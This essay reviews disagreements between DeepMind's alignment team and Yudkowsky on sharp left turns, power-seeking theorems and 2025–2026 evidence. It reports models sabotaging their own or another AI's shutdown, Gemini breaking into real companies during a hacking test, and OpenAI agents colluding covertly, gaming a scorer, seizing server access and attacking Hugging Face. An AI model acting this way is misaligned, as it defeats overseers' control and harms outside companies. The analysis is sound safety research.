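These are the questions on which team members differed from one another. A claim of Yudkowsky's that all eight disagreed with might not appear here, even if it mattered more to his conclusion.

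Christiano had argued that AI would probably help with research before deception became a problem. He expected AI to start proposing ideas and finding flaws in them well before it could double the pace of AI development, and he thought it would speed up alignment research too. An AI could become superhuman at persuasion and research around the same time, but he thought research would more likely come first because developers would train mainly for it and have many systems working on it together. He conceded that this does not solve the problem, since if people cannot solve alignment, it is fair to ask why AI systems could.

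Larsen's "alignment tax", the extra resources that alignment requires, included research, computing and engineering time. He thought it about 80 per cent likely that the first safe AGI would need more than a year of additional development. A company with a rival six months behind would lose its lead if it took that long, so the question of the alignment tax is closely tied to the question of cooperation.

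The team listed possible implications for its own work. It could help developers cooperate to avoid building unaligned AGI, through control over computing power, publication norms, and demonstrations of misalignment. It could also look for ways to limit consequentialist reasoning, such as restricting a system to narrow domains, limiting its situational awareness, or using process-based feedback, which rewards the steps a system takes instead of the result it achieves. The team also wanted better ways to monitor and control capabilities, and more work on interpretability.

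Another of the team's proposals was an experiment on Yudkowsky's warning that training a system against a detector for bad thoughts also teaches it to hide them. The experiment would measure how much this happens as systems become more capable. One respondent had called the warning an important point to be careful about, and another did not know how much of a problem it was in practice.

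## Whether alignment fails when capabilities grow quickly

One of the team's cruxes was whether AI capabilities will increase smoothly. If they do, each new model will differ only slightly from the last, and developers can fix their alignment methods as they go. If a model gains many abilities at once, methods that worked on the previous model may fail before anyone replaces them, as Soares predicted in his account of the sharp left turn.

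### How the respondents divided

In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, four respondents commented on Yudkowsky's argument 15, that capability gains will probably be fast and may break many safeguards at once. One agreed, and expected AI development and the wider world to change extremely quickly once AI reached roughly human level. Another mostly agreed, but called this a guess about the nature of intelligence. A third added that fast progress need not be discontinuous. The fourth doubted that fast gains were likely, but accepted that they would break safeguards if they happened.

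The only respondent to comment on argument 12, that working at a high level of intelligence is a drastic change from working at a lower one, mostly disagreed for a similar reason. The claim relied on a sharp left turn, which the respondent thought unlikely. Another respondent rejected argument 10, that alignment learned in safe conditions has to carry over to dangerous ones, and asked why developers would not simply train for what they want in the dangerous conditions. That works only if people survive the early mistakes, and Yudkowsky doubted they would.

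Both people who commented on argument 21, that capabilities generalize further than alignment, leaned towards agreeing with Yudkowsky. One still saw some hope, since people extend their values to new situations and an AGI might too. On argument 22, that intelligence has a simple core and alignment has none, one respondent suggested "help this agent" as a fairly simple core for alignment. Another thought some system might exist for which alignment is an attractor, a property Soares attributes only to capabilities.

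The team widely accepted argument 8, that the methods an AI learns for solving problems people want solved also work on problems they don't want it to solve. The only comment made this conditional on argument 5, that a very weak system is not enough. In a January 2023 interview, Krakovna explained why she agreed with argument 8. She doubted that the internet contains many effective plans for disempowering humanity, so a system would have to generalize beyond its training data to produce one. But AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, had found a move that no person had thought of, and she expected the ability behind such moves to be hard to remove from a system that people wanted to use to cure cancer.

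### Kumar's arguments for and against

In June 2022 Kumar collected nine arguments that capabilities generalize further than alignment and seven that they do not. Several concern simplicity. Training tends to find simple solutions before complicated ones. If a few rules of good reasoning underlie most abilities, and "do what these people mean" needs a much longer specification, training will reach general intelligence before alignment. The world may also be simpler than human values, since a few laws predict much of what happens in it.

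Kumar replied that an AI needs a great deal of knowledge about the world and something that points to the part of that knowledge people care about, rather than a full description of human values. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost millions of dollars to train but only thousands to adapt to summarizing text, which shows that pointing a capable model at a task can be cheap. It is little evidence of whether the model would still aim at the right thing in unfamiliar conditions, the subject of argument 21.

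Two later essays take opposite sides on this. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* accepts that a preference for simple solutions helps a model that acts smart in training to act smart elsewhere, but argues that it does less to help a model that acts aligned in training to act aligned elsewhere, even if the model understands what its supervisors wanted. *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) argues that judging outcomes is probably easy and treats this as much of what alignment requires. The essays disagree less than their titles suggest, because a model can judge outcomes as people would and still pursue something else.

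Soares argued that feedback during training corrects false beliefs more reliably than wrong goals. Kumar countered that developers also train on data about human preferences and put enormous effort into examples of safe behaviour. Stronger AI could help them produce more of these examples. A reader objected that such training corrects whatever earns a low score, which is not the same as what people dislike.

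Another reader took the objection further, arguing that developers who plan to notice and fix problems may fail because people often cannot tell that something went wrong, even in hindsight, whereas almost any difficult task rewards greater capability. A critic replied that feedback can shape a system without the system wanting it. For example, if an AI says it hates dogs and then denies having said so, developers can penalize the lie, which may make the AI more honest without making it care about penalties. After the two talked in person, the critic came to agree that watching behaviour and adjusting the training is not enough without some theory for interpreting the behaviour.

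Kumar's remaining arguments are easier to set side by side:

| Question | Capabilities generalize further | They do not |
|---|---|---|
| How will capable systems think? | Effective planners treat correction as an obstacle | Systems people can actually build may not be ideal planners, and narrow tools such as chip designers may need no goals in the wider world |
| What has already happened? | Humans stopped serving genetic fitness, and trained agents have learned the wrong goals | Training on human instructions has improved alignment by building on capabilities |
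| Where will the effort go? | Capabilities earn more money, and general data is cheaper than data on preferences | Developers can direct new capabilities at supervision, through debate for example |
| Will there be time to adapt? | Alignment methods are shallow, and nobody can refine them on strong systems in advance | Industry will push hard on every valuable skill, which leaves few hidden abilities to appear suddenly |

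Kumar himself called the goal misgeneralization experiments weak support. The claim in the last row is the easiest to test against later events because it predicts how progress should look from one model to the next.

### The parts of a sharp left turn

Krakovna said in the interview that the original account of the sharp left turn had seemed vague, and that team members had understood it in different ways. The account did not explain what would happen inside a machine learning system. The team wanted a more precise version partly because, if the turn was likely enough, more of its research should go towards surviving it. In August 2022, four members split the prediction into the following claims.

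| Claim | Needed for the prediction? | Argument the team found for it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Capabilities generalize to many domains | Yes | There is a most effective way to update beliefs and choose actions |
| 1a. They do so in all domains at the same time | Optional | Gains from intelligence are correlated |
| 1b. They do so in a sudden jump | Optional | None listed separately |
| 2. Alignment techniques that worked before now fail | Yes | Alignment has no simple core, and corrigibility conflicts with consequentialist reasoning |
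| 3. People cannot prevent the transition or align the system during it | Yes | The world cannot agree to avoid AGI |

The optional claims make the prediction more frightening, but it can come true without them. A rapid jump in capabilities is one of these optional claims, so someone who doubts only the jump has not rejected the whole prediction. Even Krakovna, however, gave the jump as the first claim when summarizing the post from memory in the interview.

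For claim 1, the team looked for ways a system might do much of its learning outside the training its developers control. The analogy is human culture, through which people pass on knowledge far faster than evolution changes their genes. An AI might write documents to itself, search for instructions that make it perform better, or design better ways of thinking. Training might also replace a collection of narrow tricks with one general method of learning. A system with memory might accumulate knowledge until it reached a critical point, and denying it memory might not help if its outputs changed the world in ways that affected its later inputs. An explanation of how to reason step by step might also let a system do a week's worth of thinking with the computation it previously needed for a day's.

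Capabilities could jump, as in claim 1b, if many skills were improving steadily but one missing skill held them all back. The team's main candidate for that skill was situational awareness. Once a system understood how its training and deployment worked, it could use that knowledge in every plan it made. Something similar happens on a small scale when a few examples in a language model's prompt bring out an ability it already had. That change involves no further training, so an alignment method that works only through training could not correct for it.

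Claim 3 has two versions. In the first, people do not notice the transition, either because it is too fast or because nobody is paying attention. In the second, they notice it but cannot make enough progress on alignment in time. The second version can hold even if the transition is not sudden, as long as it outpaces alignment research.

One of the post's authors later compared these claims with the consensus threat model from the November review. The author thought the consensus model needed claims 1 and 3 but not 1a or 1b, and probably needed a weaker form of claim 2, such as interpretability tools failing to detect deceptive reasoning. The author did not think most such failures would be caused by techniques being fundamentally unsuited to more powerful systems. The threat model the team judged most likely could therefore occur even if Soares was wrong about the sharp left turn.

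### A plan for getting through the turn

In November 2022 the team described the plan it found most promising if a sharp left turn happened. Developers would find a model with beneficial goals before the turn and rely on it to keep those goals as its abilities grew. A model with the goal of helping people has a reason to keep that goal, because a later version with different goals would help them less. If the plan succeeded, alignment techniques would not have to keep working during the turn.

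The order in which the model learns things matters. A model that understands its situation while it has bad goals may become deceptive, so the plan gives it good goals first. Developers would watch for signs of each property and act accordingly:

- If the model has situational awareness but no goals, start again.
- If it has undesirable goals or shows early signs of deception, start again.
- If a jump in capabilities is coming and the model is not yet aligned, start again.
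- If it has beneficial goals but no situational awareness, train it to understand its situation.

Each rule depends on identifying the model's goals and knowledge. The team hoped that interpretability and methods for extracting a model's knowledge would make this possible, but admitted that existing methods worked at a low level and were better at finding how a model stores simple facts than at identifying complicated goals. There might also be far more deceptive models than aligned ones, in which case starting again would mostly produce another deceptive model. A forecast of a jump in capabilities would not reveal whether the model was aligned, so developers might discard an aligned one. A company in a race might also be unwilling to keep starting again.

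A reader also questioned whether a model can have good goals before it has situational awareness. To want human flourishing, a model has to understand what humans and flourishing are, and the reader thought it could not understand them without situational awareness. If so, developers could not check that a model has good goals before it becomes aware of its situation. They would have to ask whether its goals stay safe as its awareness grows.

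Even a well-chosen model might not preserve its goals. It might miss small changes in them or fail to foresee where a new way of thinking would lead. The team expected some ability to reflect on goals to arrive before general planning ability, because predicting how your goals might change is easier than achieving them. Someone who is bad at planning can still see that a trip to Las Vegas might make them a gambler. But if all the important abilities arrive together (claim 1a), the model could not protect its goals until the sharp left turn had begun.

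People kept many of their values when they developed language and writing, which suggests that goals can survive a large increase in ability. But the team pointed out that people may not have preserved those values on purpose, since relationships and social status could have remained useful.

A commenter argued that the plan misses the main danger, which is that a model could keep the goals it had before its capabilities grew quickly and still become harmful, because the behaviour people liked was never the best way to achieve those goals. Krakovna replied that she counted extending goals correctly to new conditions as part of preserving them, and agreed that this was a significant challenge. She expected that a model sufficiently aligned with helping people would ask for feedback when its understanding of the world changed. The plan therefore assumes that developers have already solved most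 of the problem by producing a model with a sound goal of being helpful.

### The pace of progress to late 2026

Epoch AI, a research organization, combines results from many tests into a single Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, it found that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, almost twice as fast as before. In its figures up to September 2026, the rise since September 2024 is about 14 points a year, so progress sped up once and has been steady since. A combined score can obscure a sudden gain in one skill, but it would show a jump across most skills at once.

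The length of tasks that AI can handle has grown much faster. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time at 89 days since 2024, compared with about seven months since 2019. Later estimates are nearer four months. One possible explanation is that companies rapidly increased their use of reinforcement learning, in which case part of the acceleration would happen only once.

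METR also found in March 2026 that a correction to its method lowered its measurements of recent models by up to 20 per cent. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and by May an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached that limit. The measure is therefore no longer reliable for the strongest systems, where a sharp left turn would happen.

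AI has also begun to do more of the research that produces better AI, which is the most obvious way for progress to speed itself up. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to estimate these shares. The same month, OpenAI claimed to have a system that could do well-defined research tasks lasting a few days, under human direction. Epoch's index has not yet shown a matching acceleration, though these changes are recent and may take time to affect new models.

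Faster research does not necessarily improve every ability. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research is not enough to produce superintelligence. If he is right, claim 1a could be false even if AI systems were designing their successors.

*Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also provides evidence on how a model's conduct generalizes. Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which it wrote insecure code without telling the user. On questions unrelated to programming, the model then sometimes said that AI should enslave people, or gave dangerous advice. The effect disappeared when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was the same, so the model had apparently learned from the intent that the examples implied.

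The result partly supports Soares, because a small amount of narrow training undid much of the good behaviour that the developers had instilled. But it also shows that behaviour, as well as skill, can generalize widely. If bad behaviour in one area spreads to others, good behaviour might too, which is what Kumar's arguments against the claim require. The experiment does not show which reading is right, because the model did not become more capable during it.

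### Whether skill spreads across domains

In April 2026 a LessWrong contributor reviewed Yudkowsky's list and found it less impressive than before. The contributor thought argument 8 had turned out wrong in the way that matters, because AI companies were spending billions of dollars on training environments for particular skills, and their models improved much faster at those skills than at others. The contributor also noted that no sharp gain in capabilities had occurred, although AI companies already used their models heavily in research. Developers needed the methods for each model to work on the next one, rather than needing methods for GPT-3 to work on a 2026 model.

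A critic answered that models had improved most at software development and AI research, which were among the skills people should least want them to have. The critic thought companies could push a model a little ahead in one field, but not far ahead without improving it at everything. The reviewer asked why companies did not then train on mathematics alone, where problems are easy to produce, and wait for the gains to reach law and software. The critic replied that a model trained so narrowly would stop improving even at mathematics.

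Another participant sided more with the reviewer. The gains from reinforcement learning in OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 had spread to other skills less than this participant had thought possible, which moved their forecasts slightly later. They expected that training on more mathematics was still the best way to improve a model's mathematics. The critic agreed, and added that although models of the same generation differ according to what their makers trained them on, a new generation tends to improve across many tasks. This distinction removes much of the dispute. Nobody in the exchange had figures for how much training on software improves other skills, though the reviewer assumed that the companies had measured it.

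The companies' spending fits both views. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* takes it as a sign that models will continue to generalize poorly, since a company that expected them to learn on the job would not need to teach them each skill beforehand. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a different reason for training on many tasks. He says earlier language models began to generalize only when developers trained them on a wide range of text, and he expects the same of reinforcement learning.

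Forecasts from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, suggest that AI capabilities could grow unevenly. *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* says rapid improvement in training environments is unlikely to push overall progress above its trend. But *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will complete, half the time, software tasks that would take a person years or even decades, provided the tasks are easy to check and need few new ideas. The same post puts the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at a little below 30 per cent, about twice the earlier estimate.

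Uneven progress is a reason to doubt claim 1a, that all capabilities generalize together. It is a weaker answer to argument 8, because a system does not need every skill to be dangerous. A system that is excellent at software and research but mediocre at law could still break into computers or help build its successor.

### What each side should expect to see

Soares's view would gain support if a new model acquired many abilities it wasn't trained for and several alignment methods that had worked on its predecessor failed at the same time. The support would be stronger if the same fixes kept working between similar models but not across such a jump in abilities. His critics would gain support if models made large, broad advances and the methods still worked, or failed in ways that developers noticed and fixed before the next advance. That evidence would count only if developers had some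 way to check this other than the models' good behaviour.

So far, progress has looked more like what the critics expected. This counts against anyone who predicted a jump at or below the present level of capability, and it has given developers the series of similar models predicted in Kumar's last counterargument. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on AGI safety assumes roughly continuous progress. But the prediction concerns what happens in training when a system becomes generally capable, which a trend among weaker systems may not reveal. *Sharp Left Turn* stresses that it was never just an observation that capabilities had generalized more than alignment.

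The danger could also rise suddenly while capabilities rise smoothly. A commenter on the 2026 review imagined a series of models, each slightly better than the last. The early ones are harmless because they could not escape or deceive their developers even if they tried. Then an update no bigger than the earlier ones crosses a threshold, producing a model that can pass its safety tests dishonestly, tamper with later training and copy itself elsewhere.

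How much reassurance smooth progress provides therefore depends on where the threshold might be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader gives a sharp left turn a 50 per cent chance of happening, and thinks it equally likely at each of ten future levels of capability. If AI passes the first four levels without one, the probability drops to about 38 per cent. If the reader had thought it could happen only at the ninth or tenth level, the probability would still be 50 per cent. Soares names no level in advance, so continued smooth progress can neither refute his argument nor support it.

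## Whether training produces systems that pursue their own goals and deceive

AI systems would cause the catastrophe Yudkowsky and the DeepMind team had in mind only if they used their abilities to pursue their own goals, however quickly they gained those abilities. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* lists as one crux whether consequentialism is a powerful attractor, or whether developers can avoid "arbitrarily consequentialist systems", which would judge every plan only by its outcome.

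All three respondents who commented on argument 23, that corrigibility conflicts with consequentialist reasoning, agreed or mostly agreed with it. But one thought Yudkowsky believed that everything tends towards pure consequentialism, and rejected that view. Another thought developers could avoid building arbitrarily consequentialist systems. The third called the argument misleading and cited a comment by Christiano.

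The DeepMind alignment team disagreed with Yudkowsky about how strongly AI systems tend towards pure consequentialism, which means choosing plans only by their outcomes. Someone planning a holiday compares outcomes but never considers robbing a bank to pay for it. If training can produce systems with similar limits, a robot sent to fetch coffee might let itself be switched off even though it sees that this would delay the coffee. If all systems tend towards pure consequentialism, further training would gradually remove such limits, because each one rules out some plans that would have worked.

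Argument 16 is that training on even an exact and simple measure does not produce a system that aims at that measure. The only respondent who commented on it thought it more false than true. The respondent strongly agreed that developers do not get alignment automatically, but said that training on most measures does push a system's aims towards them, in theory and in practice. On this view, a model trained to write working software will aim at working software to some extent, and the open question is what else it will aim at.

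### A theorem about shutdown

The mathematical case for expecting agents to seek power began with *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), which Shah and Critch wrote with Alexander Turner and others. It proved that in many simple environments, most goals give an agent a reason to keep its options open. Shutdown removes every option, so most goals give the agent a reason to avoid it. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended the result to agents that choose imperfectly.

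But developers do not pick goals at random from everything possible. They train for particular behaviour, and this might remove the dangerous goals. In February 2023 two DeepMind researchers, Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, argued that it would not remove enough of them. Their proof has five steps:

1. Collect every goal that fits the agent's training, meaning every goal for which its behaviour in training was the best possible. In the platform game with the coin, both "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" belong to this set.
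2. Assume the agent learns one goal from the set, with each equally likely.
3. Put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. It can experience the shutdown state only once, but it can return to some other states for ever.
4. Take any goal in the set that makes shutdown the best choice. It must value shutdown more than any of those repeatable states, or the agent would do better by carrying on. Now swap the value of shutdown with the value of one repeatable state. The new goal favours carrying on.
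5. The swap changes nothing the agent met in training, so the new goal fits the training just as well as the old one. With *n* repeatable states, each goal that favours shutdown has *n* counterparts that oppose it. At least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

In an example with invented numbers, a robot can shut down or go to one of three rooms and stay there for ever. Each moment counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before, so staying in a room for ever is worth ten times as much as a single moment there (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on). The first goal to consider gives shutdown 50 points and the rooms 3, 2 and 1.

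| Goal | Shutdown | Room A | Room B | Room C | Best the robot can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down: 50, against 30 in room A |
| Swap with A | 3 | 50 | 2 | 1 | Stay in A: 500 |
| Swap with B | 2 | 3 | 50 | 1 | Stay in B: 500 |
| Swap with C | 1 | 3 | 2 | 50 | Stay in C: 500 |

Three of the four goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, and with 99 rooms, 99 of 100 would. The 90 per cent is the discount factor, which sets how much weight the agent gives to future rewards. A room 30 steps further away would not count towards *n* in this example, because its rewards would come too late, but it would count if the factor were 99 per cent. Agents with a higher discount factor therefore have more reasons to avoid shutdown.

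Krakovna and Kramar list six simplifying assumptions and ask for work on how likely they are to hold. They assume that the agent learns a goal, that this goal is drawn at random from the set, and that the agent is patient. They also assume that the numbers of states and actions are finite, that no state has a negative value, and that the new situation is so different that the agent can never get back to anything it saw in training.

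The conclusion depends heavily on several of these assumptions. If the robot lost points in every room, it would shut down to stop the losses. If developers had rehearsed shutdown in similar situations, training would have excluded many of the goals that resist it. The assumption that the goal is chosen at random matters most, because real training favours some solutions over others. If training strongly favoured "do what these people ask", the number of other goals that fit the data would hardly matter.

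The theorem also doesn't cover deception. Ngo adds that step by arguing separately that a misaligned system that behaves well to avoid penalties earns high reward, and that this strengthens the goal behind its good behaviour.

### Thorstad's objections

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that such theorems give little support to the prediction of catastrophe. He raises five objections.

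Thorstad calls the first objection "premise shifting", and it is the only one for which he names Krakovna and Kramar. Their proof is about avoiding shutdown, but the argument for catastrophe needs agents that pursue power so far that humanity permanently loses its own. For example, Thorstad would find money useful for many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

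The second objection is that the theorems describe an agent clever enough to defeat humanity but too simple in its thinking to consider reasons against doing so. The third is that they assume almost nothing about the designers. In a 2015 model by Soares and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an agent strips resources from any region of the universe it does not care about. Thorstad finds this unsurprising, since he treats things he cares little about, such as coffee beans, the same way. He adds that the designers could simply make the agent care a great deal about the region where people live.

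Krakovna and Kramar partly avoid this third objection, since they count only goals that fit the training the designers chose. But they treat every arrangement of values outside that training as equally likely. Carlsmith had considered a related reply, that training a system not to seek power may not be very hard when people are trying to do it, as no one was during evolution. He was still inclined to expect that systems that plan with the wrong objectives would seek power by default.

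Thorstad's fourth objection is that the threat may be easy to fix. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can enter but never leave, where it does harmless things like count sheep. In the example above, suppose shutdown led to 100 such states, and the robot could stay in any of them for ever. If one state is worth far more than the rest, about 97 per cent of the ways to arrange the values would put that state in Dreamland, so the same counting method would predict that most robots go there willingly.

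Dreamland poses a dilemma for anyone who relies on counting states. A sophisticated agent might see that all the states in Dreamland are much the same and treat them as one, but then the number of states doesn't help much in predicting what agents will do. Or the agent might prefer Dreamland, in which case developers have an easy way to retire it. Thorstad raises this objection to *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, but Krakovna and Kramar count states in the same way.

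The fifth objection is that the agents are amoral. Someone who meets an old lady could help her, insult her, mug her or murder her. Nobody concludes that a moderately decent person will probably do something bad just because most of the options are bad.

These objections make the theorem much less useful as a forecast, but they do not affect the simpler observation that a system with a long-term goal can usually achieve it better while switched on. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends a limited version of that observation and argues that it predicts behaviour better where an agent could gain absolute or nearly absolute power. A little extra power may not be worth the effort for a particular goal, but total control would help with nearly any goal. Present systems have no opportunity to gain such control, so their restraint is weak evidence of how systems with that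 opportunity would behave.

### How strong the evidence looked in 2023

In her interview with AI Impacts, Krakovna estimated that there was about a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction within 15 years, and said she worried most about this happening through misaligned power-seeking. Her estimate matches the bottom of the range she had given for DeepMind's alignment staff, but that range was for existential catastrophe at any time, which is a broader event.

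One of her main uncertainties was whether AI systems would pursue goals, partly because a system that has only learned rules of thumb can seem to have a goal in the situations where people test it. Power-seeking was similarly hard to distinguish from ordinary sensible action. She mentioned sycophancy, in which a language model agrees with its user whatever the facts, as a possible present-day case of power-seeking, since it might increase the model's influence. But she thought training had probably strengthened this habit by accident. She thought existing systems were not goal-directed enough to demonstrate power-seeking.

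She estimated that her opinion was based roughly 60 per cent on conceptual arguments and 40 per cent on examples, but said she was "pulling this out of the air a little bit".

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* drew on that interview and five others, none with a researcher sceptical of existential risk. It called the evidence "concerning but inconclusive" because there were strong conceptual arguments for power-seeking but almost no observations of it. Language models with more RLHF were more likely to say that they wanted to gain power or avoid shutdown, but they could have been repeating text from their training data. The review found no public example of an AI system that had actually sought power for a misaligned goal.

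The conceptual case rested partly on theorems, including Krakovna and Kramar's, that Thorstad criticized a year later. If his objections are right, that case is weaker than it appeared in the review. The empirical evidence has changed more, because AI agents now work for hours or days at a time and their developers have seen some of them do things nobody wanted.

### Four explanations for bad behaviour

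A report that an AI "resisted shutdown" or "broke into a company" could have several explanations, and different evidence would support each.

| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Specification gaming | Rewarded examples of similar behaviour in the training records |
| Goal misgeneralization | No rewarded examples, and competent pursuit of the same wrong goal in varied new situations |
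| Misaligned power-seeking | Attempts to gain access or control stop when the extra power would no longer help |
| Badly set-up test, with conflicting instructions or real targets that look simulated | The behaviour disappears when testers correct the fault |

The first two concern where a wrong goal came from, and power-seeking can occur alongside either of them. A faulty test can also bring out a goal the system already had.

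### Models that resisted shutdown

In 2025 Palisade Research, an organization that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, gave language models maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. According to *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of the first 100 runs. Three OpenAI models sometimes sabotaged it even when instructed to allow the shutdown.

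In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested, at Shah's suggestion, whether unclear instructions could explain the behaviour. The researchers built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each condition.

| Instruction to the model | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance word about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
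| Allowing shutdown takes priority over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| Shut down after submitting the answers | 100% |

The 7 per cent figure overstates how often the model resisted, because the researchers counted anything except an immediate request for the next problem as a failure, including attempts to save work or hand in answers early. In the second condition, though, the model sometimes tried to disable the shutdown script. Whenever it failed to comply in that condition, it wrote in its reasoning that it had to finish the task or at least keep its progress.

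In the last row, Gemini never resisted shutdown once the maths was finished, though an agent with a lasting goal of its own would still have had a reason to stay on. The fourth row is also evidence against a wish to survive. The same clear instructions worked on o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, in 500 runs each. The researchers concluded that the original result came mainly from conflicting instructions and was better evidence of a risk of accidents than of misalignment.

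They did not claim to have ruled out a mild preference for survival. A true failure rate of about 0.3 per cent could still produce 1,000 runs without a failure. In a third of the runs where Gemini had no advance notice and failed to comply, its output also suggested that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle. With advance notice, this rose to 89 per cent of the failures. A model that treats the message as a possible part of a puzzle may behave differently when the threat is real.

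Clearer instructions worked less well elsewhere. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, in which behaviour depended heavily on the wording and position of the instruction. Oddly, models followed it less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers put their general instructions. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 97 per cent of Palisade's runs after stricter instructions, up from 93 per cent, which makes ambiguity a poor explanation for its resistance.

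A commenter on the Google DeepMind study thought it had missed the point. The commenter argued that the model had worked out that shutdown would stop it from finishing its task, which is the reasoning behind instrumental convergence. Clear instructions outweighed that reasoning in this case, but developers cannot list every harmful action that might help with some task. One of the researchers answered that resisting shutdown to finish a task is different from a general tendency to preserve oneself, which training might instil. He thought the task explained everything they had seen. The commenter replied that no separate general drive was needed, because a system that thought harder would apply the same reasoning to more tasks.

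The commenter is right that the reasoning is the same, but the source of the unwanted goal still matters to a developer, because a goal that comes from the prompt can be removed by changing the prompt. A better test would be to train a goal into the model and then give it clear instructions that conflict with that goal.

Results from 2026 are mixed. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind study in which scheming and sabotage for self-preservation dropped to almost nothing once the prompts no longer stressed the importance of the goal. The researchers found that businesses almost never use such language. But in experiments by a team from Berkeley and Santa Cruz, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another AI in 99.7 per cent of trials if the two had a history of friendly interaction. Song, a member of that team,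 said their prompts did not press the model to achieve its goals.

The second result is harder to explain by conflicting instructions. Power-seeking also doesn't explain it well, since Fortune does not report that saving the other AI helped with the model's task. The model may have been imitating the loyalty of people in its training data. Researchers could test this by varying how useful the other AI was and how friendly it had been, to see which affected the model's behavior.

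These experiments all test what models are inclined to do. In 2025, Google DeepMind researchers also measured whether models could evade oversight and reason about their own situation, and found no concerning level of either ability. That was reassuring about the models of the time, but much stronger ones have since appeared.

### The Gemini break-ins

In September 2026 Google confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a test of its hacking skills in May. An outside firm, Irregular, ran the test. According to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*, the model's target was a fictional company, but a real company had the same name, and Gemini guessed a password to get into its systems. Gemini then searched the web, found login details that two other companies had left public,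 and used them to get into those companies' systems. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) noted that Google had been one of the few AI companies without a disclosed lapse of this kind.

Irregular said Gemini was not supposed to have internet access, as Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports. Google said the model did no harm, was not misaligned and stopped each time it realised a company was real. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said the model had mistaken the sites for part of the test.

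A badly set-up test explains most of this. The testers had asked for a break-in, and the model was wrong about whose systems it was attacking. If it wanted access for some purpose of its own, it had little reason to stop. But the account of why it stopped comes from Google, which has an interest in the answer. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) adds that Anthropic's Claude, in a similar incident, carried on after realising it had reached real companies. The same mistake by testers led to different behaviour in different models, so part of the explanation has to lie in the models.

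Gemini's full record would show when its output first suggested that a target might be real and how much it did afterwards. Repeating the test with realistic simulated companies, and having the model lose its score if it stopped, would help even more.

### The attack on Hugging Face

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the most serious case so far in detail. In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an AI has to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and retrieve some data as proof. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages and set up a shared board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

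Within hours they had worked out how to produce the proof for any task without doing the task. They then looked for a way to fool the scorer, because they believed it would also check how they had got the proof, a check OpenAI had never switched on. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

This was cheating on a test, so it looks like specification gaming, but under the definition in the team's 2022 review it counts as that only if training had rewarded similar behaviour. OpenAI has said that agents were using unsanctioned message boards during training from May onwards. If those agents earned reward by cheating together, this was specification gaming. If they earned reward only for honest work and still learned to satisfy the scorer by any means, it was goal misgeneralization. METR had not agreed with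 OpenAI to investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so its report does not establish which it was.

The agents also sought power in a limited sense. They gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal servers, recruited other agents and broke into an outside company, all to reach a goal nobody had intended. Their interest in Hugging Face fell after it yielded nothing useful about the scorer, though many of their runs had also ended by then. This behavior goes well beyond the evidence available in 2023, when the review found no such case. But the agents' goal was a passing score, and nothing METR found shows that they wanted lasting control over anything.

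They did not protect themselves as the shutdown theorem might suggest, either. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own runs, because the results would help the others. Many of these volunteers had little to lose, since they expected the scorer to disqualify them anyway. Still, a system that pursues a shared goal may sacrifice individual copies, and developers who look only for self-preservation would miss such a system.

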